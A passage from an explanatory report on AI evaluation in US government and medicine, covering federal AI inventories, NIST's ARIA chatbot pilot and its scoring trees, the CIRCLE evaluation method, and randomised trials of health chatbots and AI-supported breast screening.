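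Brookings compared the 2025 inventory with the previous year's, which used similar risk categories from the Biden administration, and found that 32 uses had lost their high-risk label. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another 175 uses kept the label, so most agencies were not simply relabelling AI to avoid the requirements. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports a more suspicious case. In July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tracking tool back to "pilot", though it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the entries on its safeguards. The agency also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated since 2019 how likely people with immigration cases were to abscond. The memo may have led to this retirement,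 as intended, but the agency published no reason.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Colorado's repealed law used a similar test. Such a test would leave agencies fewer excuses, but it would also cover many tools that barely matter.

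### When a person makes the final decision

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review provides the justification for the decision. OPM wanted to reassure agencies it thought were too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards for high-impact AI.

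OPM's argument holds if a recruiter reads every application, but not if the recruiter opens only the top-ranked ones. An agency that relies on this argument therefore needs evidence of how its staff use the tool, and staff time is scarce. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

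Managers at the Small Business Administration similarly said that a pilot with the data company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed and noted that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general has the better argument, because a fraud flag can start an investigation of someone who did nothing wrong. The agency has agreed to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

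### What the usual tests leave out

Ho and colleagues think that even full compliance with the memos would leave a large gap. They compare the four most common ways of evaluating AI, including *red teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system fail), with three that government has long used for other programmes. Those three are randomised trials, often run as part of a pilot; *quality assurance*, or regular checks of work against a standard; and *performance measurement*, which tracks indicators against targets.

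| Method | Usual timing | Can it show cause? | Period covered | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Before deployment | No | Short | Narrow |
| Red teaming | Before deployment | No | Short | Medium |
| Impact assessments | Before development | No | Medium | Broad |
| Audits | After deployment | No | Long | Broad |
| Pilots and randomised trials | During early deployment | Yes | Medium | Broad |
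| Quality assurance | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |
| Performance measurement | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |

The column on cause matters most to Ho and Martin's argument, because methods without a control group cannot show whether a tool changed anything. They helped Colorado's labour department run a randomised trial to test an AI tool that helps staff gather facts about benefit claims. Reviewers liked the tool, and results looked better than in the past. But it did not save time compared with a control group, so an agency relying on user feedback would have bought it for a benefit it didn't deliver. The tool may have made different reviewers' work more consistent, which could be a reason to buy it anyway.

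The ratings describe each method at its best. For example, audits are rated as broad, but New York's bias audits measure little besides selection or scoring rates.

### Older laws that already allow better tests

Agencies can run better tests under existing law, according to Ho and colleagues. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results with a balanced set of indicators, and explain shortfalls. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of important questions about their programmes. Federal purchasing rules let agencies demand prototypes, inspect what they buy, and make vendors prove that a product meets the contract's standards. These requirements and rules are also more firmly established than the memos, which a new administration can rescind, as OMB did in 2025 with a memo barely a year old.

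Ho and colleagues would measure the performance of every AI project, add quality assurance through purchase contracts, and reserve randomised trials for the projects with the highest stakes. This is a sensible way to scale evaluation, since nobody could run 3,600 trials.

But the older laws allow good evaluation more than they require it, so agencies are under little pressure to do it. They also have few people to do the work. The Evidence Act largely lets agencies choose what to study. Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 does not mention AI. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees and fewer than five full-time evaluation staff.

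### The 215-day target for disability claims

An agency can measure its performance and still learn little about its AI. In 2023 the Social Security Administration, for example, aimed to decide initial disability claims in 164 days on average and took 218. In its performance plan for 2025, it set a target of 215 days and repeatedly mentioned automation as a way to reduce backlogs. It had also reported a new machine-learning tool for identifying high-risk claims. Ho and colleagues found almost nothing in the plan about how the agency would measure the accuracy of such tools. The agency has a separate accuracy goal, but it tracks total overpayments and underpayments across the agency's programmes.

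Suppose staff take an average of 218 days per claim and decide 5 percent of claims wrongly. The agency then sends a tenth of its claims through a tool that saves 30 days on each but gets 20 percent of them wrong. The average falls to 215 days, and the agency meets its target. The overall error rate rises only from 5 to 6.5 percent, even though the tool's error rate is four times that of staff. Total payment figures could obscure the problem even more, because they include people whose claims the agency approved years ago and might leave out people it wrongly refused.

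The agency's real tools may be accurate, and may even make fewer mistakes than staff do, but the plan would not show whether this is so. To find out, the agency could have experienced officers decide a random sample of the same claims again without seeing the tool's output. It could then publish the tool's error rate next to the number of days.

### Targets chosen to be met

The Social Security target also illustrates the main objection to judging systems by measured outcomes. After missing its goal by 54 days, the agency set a new one only three days below its actual result. That may have been realistic, but critics of the 1993 law, whom Ho and colleagues cite, observed that agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. Homeland Security reported that a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo was "over target" on every measure. The measures included uptime, the value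 of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding, but not false alarms, so a system that wrongly stopped more travellers could have scored higher.

Private firms can also design products to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software recognised the laboratory procedure and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) examines the case, which became public in 2015. It resembled a 1990s scandal over truck engines, according to Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, so regulators already had a warning. OMB encourages agencies to check for the equivalent problem in AI, which is a model trained on the test questions.

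Performance-based regulation sets an outcome and lets firms choose how to reach it. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) does not reject it, but argues that the case for it remains largely theoretical and that regulators should compare it with the alternatives and consider how they would enforce each one. For AI, Coglianese has since favoured requiring organisations to manage risk through impact assessments and audits, in work that Ho and colleagues cite. OMB's memo mostly does this already, but the federal inventories show that this approach has a weakness too, because an agency can complete the paperwork without learning whether its system works.

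Measuring several things at once makes gaming harder if gaming one measure worsens the result on another. For example, a tool that gains speed by guessing will lose accuracy. But Homeland Security had several measures and beat its targets on all of them, so at least one measure has to be able to produce results that would embarrass the agency. For its targeting system, that could be the share of flagged travellers who turned out to be harmless.

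Independent evaluators have less reason to choose flattering measures. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with pollution auditors in India, who normally worked for the factories they inspected. The auditors reported more truthfully when researchers had them assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. OMB's internal reviewer is much less independent, because the reviewer works for the same agency as the system's developers. Outside expertise is also hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, reports that some agencies struggled to get technical experts even to assess contractors' proposals. A federal office that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015 no longer exists.

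Unannounced checks can catch a system that behaves differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Researchers exposed the cars' emissions by measuring them on the road, where the software did not detect a test. The Social Security Administration could do something similar by withholding a tool's output from staff for a random sample of claims and changing the sample every month. The vendor couldn't prepare for the check, and the agency would get a comparison group without setting up a separate trial.

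## NIST's pilot test of seven chatbot applications

Federal agencies have to test high-impact AI in a way that reflects its real use, which is hard to do with a chatbot. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tried one method in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, and NIST (2025) published the results in a report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

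### Three tasks, each tested three ways

NIST gave the applications everyday tasks that stood in for more serious ones. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a person's diet. This task represented the risks of personalised AI, such as ignoring someone's needs or treating them with bias. In Pathfinder, it had to give travel advice without confidently stating things that were false. These stand-ins let members of the public attack a product without handling real secrets.

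Each task came with a *guardrail*, a rule about what the application may tell the user and what it must withhold. NIST counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations, so a TV assistant that refused every question would fail.

The first level of testing, *model testing*, used a fixed script of eight prompts for the meal planner, five for travel and three for television. The prompts included a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease, and another for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". At the second level, red teamers tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting the travel application to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. At the third level, *field testing*, ordinary users planned a meal or trip of their choosing and stopped when they had the information they wanted.

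The red teaming was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the exercise, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in September and October 2024. Only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers contributed to the published scores, according to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which describes the scoring method and applies it to three of the applications.

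Both groups filled in questionnaires. Seven annotators also read the 508 conversations and made 1,582 annotations on matters such as whether the application broke a guardrail or gave outdated information. Greenberg and colleagues mention only 196 annotated sessions, presumably because they cover fewer applications.

### How the meal planner scored 6.30

NIST combined all these judgments in a *measurement tree*. Each answer becomes a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores for higher risk. These scores are at the bottom of the tree, each branch summarises the scores below it, and a single number at the top summarises the branches. The top number measures what NIST calls validity and reliability risk, roughly the risk that the application fails to do what its intended use requires.

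The table gives NIST's scores for the meal planner.

| Level of test | Who judged | Scores on each item | Branch | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Annotators | 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24, 5.95 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | Annotators | 3.15, 3.05, 4.24, 3.35, 3.26, 4.88, 3.27, 4.69 | 3.74 | 3.39 |
| Red teaming | Red teamers | 1.89, 4.20 | 3.05 | |
| Field testing | Annotators | 1.88, 2.92, 2.50, 5.12, 1.79, 3.32, 7.42 | 3.56 | 2.80 |
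| Field testing | Field testers | 1.67, 2.03, 3.59, 1.67, 3.33 | 2.03 | |

In model testing, the annotators scored the application 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for the quality of its responses and 5.33 for guardrail violations. The average is 6.30 once the two remaining items, how current and how useful the information was, are included. Nobody filled in a questionnaire at this level, because an engineer usually ran the script, so 6.30 is also the score for the whole level.

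For red teaming, the annotators' eight scores average 3.74 and the red teamers' two average 3.05. The average of these two branch scores is 3.39. For field testing, the annotators' seven scores average 3.56. The field testers' five scores average 2.46, but the published figure is their median, 2.03. Averaging 3.56 and 2.03 gives 2.80.

The overall score is 6.30, the highest score among the three levels. This matches the method in Greenberg and colleagues, which takes the maximum at the top of the tree and averages below it, though field testing may also use medians.

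### What a buyer can learn from the tree

Suppose a school district is considering the meal planner for its kitchens. The overall score of 6.30 suggests a moderate risk but doesn't show what might go wrong. The branches show that the application did much worse on the script than with real users. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the users missed problems that the annotators spotted, the application handles single automated prompts badly, or the script doesn't resemble the way people plan meals. The first explanation should worry the district much more than the third. The district could find out which is right by writing 200 prompts based on its pupils' diets and having a dietitian check the answers.

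Taking the worst level is a cautious choice. Averaging the three levels would have given 4.16 and hidden much of the trouble found in model testing. But using the maximum makes the result sensitive to chance. Suppose the true risk is 3 at every level, and each test is equally likely to give a score of 2 or 4. The highest of the three scores will then be 4 in seven cases out of eight, so the application will usually look riskier than it is. The meal planner's overall score is based entirely on eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that its high scores come from small samples.

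Averaging can have the opposite effect lower in the tree. The annotators' branch in field testing gives equal weight to seven items, including guardrail violations and irrelevant information. If an application scored 10 for guardrail violations and 0 on everything else, the branch would score only 1.43. A parent of a child with a nut allergy would not consider that application low risk. NIST plans to explore giving items different weights, which would help, but someone would still have to decide how much worse a dangerous recipe is than an irrelevant paragraph.

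The tree at least lets the district disagree with NIST's choices, because it can see the scores for each item and combine them differently. It could ignore irrelevant information and look only at guardrails, which the annotators scored 5.33 in model testing, 4.24 in red teaming and 2.50 in field testing. In *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST division chief Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is "often insufficient" for such complex systems. NIST still publishes one, and a busy official may well read only that number.

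### When users and annotators disagree

The TV application scored 5.00 with field testers and 3.58 with annotators who read the field-testing conversations. The users seem more worried than the experts only because the 5.00 is a median. The field testers' five scores were 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.00 for revealing spoilers. Their average is 3.33, which is lower than the annotators' score. If the average had been used, field testing would have scored 3.46 instead of 4.29, red teaming would have been the worst level, and the application's overall score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55.

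A score of 5.00 also probably doesn't represent much unhappiness. Field testers rated helpfulness from 1 to 7. If NIST spread those ratings evenly over its scale from 0 to 10, a score of 5.00 corresponds to a rating of 4, the midpoint, which would mean the users were lukewarm.

The two groups mostly answered different questions, but both judged whether the application had broken its guardrail. The annotators' score of 3.26 showed more concern than the users' 0.00. The application may have been too careful and withheld harmless facts about a series. The annotators would have recorded this as a violation, while the users would have noticed no spoilers and found the answers incomplete. Alternatively, the application may have revealed spoilers that users who had not seen the series failed to recognise. Determining which explanation is right would require reading the conversations.

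Users' ratings should count for more when the question is whether the application helped them, because only they know what they wanted. Experts' ratings should count for more when users can't recognise a mistake. Someone newly diagnosed with coeliac disease may be happy with a recipe that contains soy sauce, not knowing that most soy sauce is made with wheat. Averaging the two groups' ratings is hard to justify in either case. A satisfied user and an alarmed expert can produce the same average as two people with mild concerns, although the first pair may have found a dangerous product that people trust.

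The experts' judgments also need checking. Annotators recorded a guardrail violation in 185 judgments and no violation in 445, and couldn't tell in another 111. NIST also lists a smaller set of "calibrated" judgments, with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. The violation rate was 29 percent in the first set, excluding the undecided cases, and 18 percent in the second. The sets may cover different conversations, so the gap doesn't measure error, but a buyer would want to know why the rates differ before relying on either.

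### Does the test measure what it is meant to?

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluating generative AI poses the same kind of measurement problem. Greenberg and colleagues summarise the framework of Wallach and colleagues as having four levels: a broad concept, a precise version that can be measured, the instruments for measuring it, and the resulting observations.

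For the meal planner, the broad concept might be respect for people's dietary needs. A precise definition could be that the application never recommends an ingredient the user has ruled out and never refuses a safe recipe. The instrument could be a set of requests from people with known allergies, plus instructions for a dietitian who marks the answers. The observations are the dietitian's marks. If the final score is misleading, an evaluator can go back through these steps to find the mistake. For example, the definition may have left out religious diets, or the dietitian's instructions may have been unclear.

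NIST decided which questions would count as evidence of validity and reliability only after the testing had finished, and says that future evaluations can decide this at the design stage. The order matters because questions written for another purpose may be poor measures of validity and reliability. In red teaming, for example, an unnatural conversational style counts towards the meal planner's risk score, although a stilted recipe can be safe.

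A test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Evaluators can check this by seeing whether different indicators of the same concept broadly agree, and whether each indicator separates products that differ. NIST's indicator for irrelevant information does badly on the second check. The travel, TV and meal applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming, although they were different models doing different tasks. These scores seem more likely to reflect how the annotators used the scale, or how NIST converted their answers, than a real similarity between the chatbots. Only two annotators worked on this category, and they made 65 annotations.

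Field testing should have high *ecological validity*, the extent to which results carry over to real settings, because people asked about things that interested them. The stand-in tasks are less convincing. A language model may have learned the ending of a famous series from thousands of web pages, while a company's confidential files are more likely to sit in a database that the chatbot can search. Preventing spoilers depends mainly on whether the model withholds what it learned, but protecting the files depends at least as much on who has permission to open them. NIST could test whether spoilers predict other leaks by giving the same applications invented personal records to protect and comparing the results. Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of the scoring method as future work.

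The samples were also too small to detect rare failures. If an application gave dangerous advice in 15 percent of conversations, and 19 people had one conversation each, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of them saw a failure. Greenberg and colleagues do not yet calculate the uncertainty in the scores, so they use the trees to describe each application rather than to rank them. NIST also warns against comparing the three applications. The travel application's score of 2.88 does not mean it is safer than the meal planner, because the tasks, prompts and possible mistakes were all different.

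The pilot also did not measure deployment effects. Field testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip, but their answers did not count towards the score, and the test ended with the questionnaire. Nobody compared the meal planner with a cookbook or a web search, so a product with a high risk score might still be safer than what people use now.

Ordinary benchmarks have many of the same problems. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, sampled and scored what they were meant to measure, and only about 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from 2026, that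 consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". By these standards the ARIA pilot was fairly transparent, since anyone can recalculate its scores and find the weak indicators.

### Taking the method into workplaces

Reva Schwartz was the first author of the pilot's plan, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 she and other researchers published *Reality Check*, which called for reorganising AI evaluation around AI's real-world effects. Some of them then developed a procedure for doing this and presented it at a 2026 conference in *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027). The name stands for the procedure's six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend.

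They illustrate the stages with a school that is considering using a chatbot in class. In the first stage, the evaluators ask teachers, school leaders and families what they hope for and what worries them. Suppose the main worry is over-reliance, where teachers and pupils let the chatbot make decisions they should make themselves. In the second stage, the evaluators identify observable signs of over-reliance, such as teachers reviewing the chatbot's material less carefully than before, and design tests for them. They run those tests with suitable people in the third stage and analyse the results in the fourth. In the fifth, they explain the findings to the people who must decide, and in the sixth, they monitor the chatbot in use.

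ARIA tested whether a chatbot's answers were good enough. CIRCLE is also meant to measure how those answers affect people's work over months, such as teachers losing the habit of preparing lessons. A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still have this effect, and no test of single conversations would detect it.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) covers the first stage. Its example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that is considering software to rank applicants for safety-critical control-room jobs. *Context specification* starts with questions in the staff's own words and connects each to a concept that evaluators can define and measure.

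| What people at the rail operator ask | Concept | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity | Total staff hours per hire, with and without the tool |
| Are staff losing skills by relying on it? | Over-reliance | How well recruiters rank applicants when the tool is switched off |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has had to answer for past hiring mistakes, and who would now |
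| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Interview and job offers by group and region, before and after |

The questions and concepts come from Holmes and colleagues, and the last column lists ways an evaluator might follow them up. The first question is a good one because a supplier could truthfully advertise faster shortlisting even if recruiters spent the saved hours checking the system's work. Anna's interviews created this kind of extra review work.

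Context specification produces a *context brief*, which sets out the concepts, the evidence each one needs, and what remains uncertain. The brief also separates questions that evaluators can answer on a computer from those that require watching people at work. For example, the rail operator can check on a computer whether the software ranks identical qualifications consistently, but it has to observe recruiters to learn whether they read past the first ten names when they are tired.

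Writing a brief also makes an organisation decide what would count as failure before it sees the results. But the people who write the brief control what the evaluation tests. A rail operator that interviews its managers but not rejected applicants will probably end up with a brief about speed. Holmes and colleagues want the process to include people who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria, but applicants have no obvious way to take part, and an employer has little reason to seek them out.

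Holmes and colleagues also allow a language model to stand in for the people concerned when an organisation can't easily consult them. This costs little, and a model can summarise hiring policies. But it would be a poor substitute for the staff, because the shortcuts people take under time pressure rarely appear in those policies. Holmes and colleagues recognise that this kind of knowledge usually has to come directly from people. The organisations most tempted to use a model may therefore be the ones that most need to interview their staff.

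There is little evidence yet that either method leads to better decisions. The school and the rail operator are illustrations and don't show what happened to an organisation that followed the advice. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) applies CIRCLE to planning field tests and red teaming, which adds some practical detail but doesn't show whether the results justify the cost. To find out, researchers could recruit similar organisations to consider the same tool, give a random half of them help with context specification, and check a year later which half had abandoned bad purchases sooner. The ARIA pilot offers some indirect support, since testing with people turned up complaints that the script had missed, but the pilot didn't follow the later stages of CIRCLE.

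The amount of annotation work is likely to be the main obstacle to wider testing. The pilot needed 1,582 annotations for seven applications, or 226 each. At that rate, testing the roughly 3,600 AI uses in federal inventories would take more than 800,000 annotations. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public red teaming can be repeated in most countries, and point to a challenge in Singapore that covered nine countries and languages. Recruiting volunteers to attack a chatbot does seem manageable, but someone still has to read its answers. Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may be unable to carry out the full procedure alone, and suggest sharing methods and tools. Several hospitals or school districts buying the same product could share one evaluation and check locally only what differs between them.

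### What NIST did next

NIST has since begun helping other organisations run tests of this kind. Its website lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, which sets out the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. In August, NIST had asked for comments on a broader draft in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages, in which an organisation chooses its own combination of tests based on what it wants to know.

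The same month, NIST also launched a programme much closer to conventional benchmarking. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that it tests models on data developers cannot see in advance, beginning with image analysis. Hidden data makes it harder to train a model on the test. The ARIA pilot did little to prevent such training in its model testing, and anyone can now read the script. The new programme is also easier to repeat across many models, but it has no equivalent of the field testers who found the TV application incomplete.

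ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research, and Przybocki expects agencies and industries to adapt later versions to the risks they are willing to accept. A school district using the manual would therefore have to decide for itself whether 6.30 was too high.

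## Medical AI in trials: advice chatbots and breast screening

NIST's pilot did not compare its chatbots with what people use now. Medical researchers make such comparisons with randomised trials, and published two large ones on AI in early 2026. One tested chatbots that advise the public on symptoms, and the other tested software that helps radiologists look for breast cancer.

### Asking a chatbot what is wrong

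For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two written cases and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the ten cases until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know that answer, listed the conditions that someone in each case should consider.

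The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case and asked them the same two questions.

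| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did.

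People chose the right course of action about equally often with either source of help. That choice matters more than naming the condition, because someone with a blood clot in the lung needs to get to a hospital whether or not they know what it is called. About 43 percent of all answers were right, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

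The University of Oxford (2026), which led the study, rightly warned that chatbots present risks to people seeking medical advice because they tend to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. However, people using search engines chose the wrong course of action about as often as those using chatbots. The trial therefore gives patients little reason to switch from a search engine to one of these chatbots, and health services little reason to pay for one.

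The models' score of 94.9 percent also somewhat overstates their accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a model that lists several possibilities has an advantage over a person who names one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average.

### How the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the full case, but about 69 percent of the time in conversation with participants. At most about a third of participants then gave a relevant condition in their answer, so people often did not use one the model had named.

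To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models often didn't ask for missing information, as doctors are trained to do.

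The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Bean told The New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences." The newspaper's article *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two participants with the same case, a bleed around the brain, who sent GPT-4o very similar messages. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. It told the other that they might have a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark, quiet room.

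Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants had trouble picking it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, which was only slightly better than the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom, then used it to check the model's suggestions.

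The researchers tried two ways to predict these problems without recruiting 1,298 people. First, they gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20. Second, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not help predict which cases real people would get wrong. A better simulation may be possible, but someone would have to check it against real users before relying on it.

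### Whether newer chatbots have closed the gap

Developers had replaced all three models with better ones by the time the results came out. Later studies suggest how to improve the conversations, but none repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, so it is unclear whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one.

The largest of these studies, Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot. In one version the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information, either by asking set questions or by continuing for a minimum number of turns. A chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses counted as accurate if it included the one the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. By this measure, the four versions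 were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the user-led one. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations but could not ask questions of their own.

This is good evidence that a chatbot should interview the user, which would address the missing symptoms in the Oxford conversations. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not the user's decision, so their study doesn't show what people do with the answer. Only 1,228 participants, about 9 percent, reported a diagnosis to compare with the list, and the study had no group without a chatbot.

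General-purpose models apparently still do not question people by default before advising them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four cases that open with vague messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it." The leg turns out to be swollen on one side after a long journey, which suggests a blood clot. In nine of 12 runs, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, this happened in none of the 12.

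The instruction did not fix everything. In a case of vomiting, the crucial fact was that the patient had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. Only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply with the instruction, and none did without it. The study was small and used scripted or simulated patients, which Bean and colleagues found to be a poor substitute for people, but it does show that part of the problem is easy to fix. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), Clive Flashman of the charity Patient Safety Learning argues instead for teaching the public to use these tools. That may help too, but a developer can change one instruction for every user at once, while a health service would have to teach millions of people which symptoms matter.

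A product made for health questions does not necessarily do better. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on written cases (results cited in *CARE-Bench*, 2026). It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. Making it more cautious would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, sending more healthy people to crowded emergency departments.

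A Chinese trial may provide a closer comparison. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), 6,360 people read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess, then used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine and answered again. Recording the first guess lets researchers see whether a tool helped people correct a wrong answer or led them to abandon a right one. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry contains no results.

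### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

The Swedish trial tested a much narrower function. Radiologists in Sweden normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) twice, although they are in short supply, according to Lund University's account of the trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared double reading with a procedure in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

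Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two procedures in equal proportions. They excluded 19 from the analysis, which left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
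| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive cancers found between screenings | 75 | 89 |

Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers, and in both groups about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups, and the gain was larger in women with extremely dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour. Among these women, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

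The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 percent in interim results, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news site ecancer. If 1,000 mammograms normally need 2,000 readings, that cut leaves 1,120. Ignoring any extra readings to settle disagreements, 880 of the mammograms would then have one reader and 120 would have two.

The trial compared whole procedures, so it does not show how well the software reads mammograms without a radiologist. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the image. A hospital that used only one of these features could not assume it would get the same results.

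### Why cancers between screenings matter more

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Many grow quickly, and they are the cancers a screening programme most needs to catch sooner. The number of cancers detected is a less reliable measure because some tumours found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding one of these raises the count but exposes a woman to treatment she did not need.

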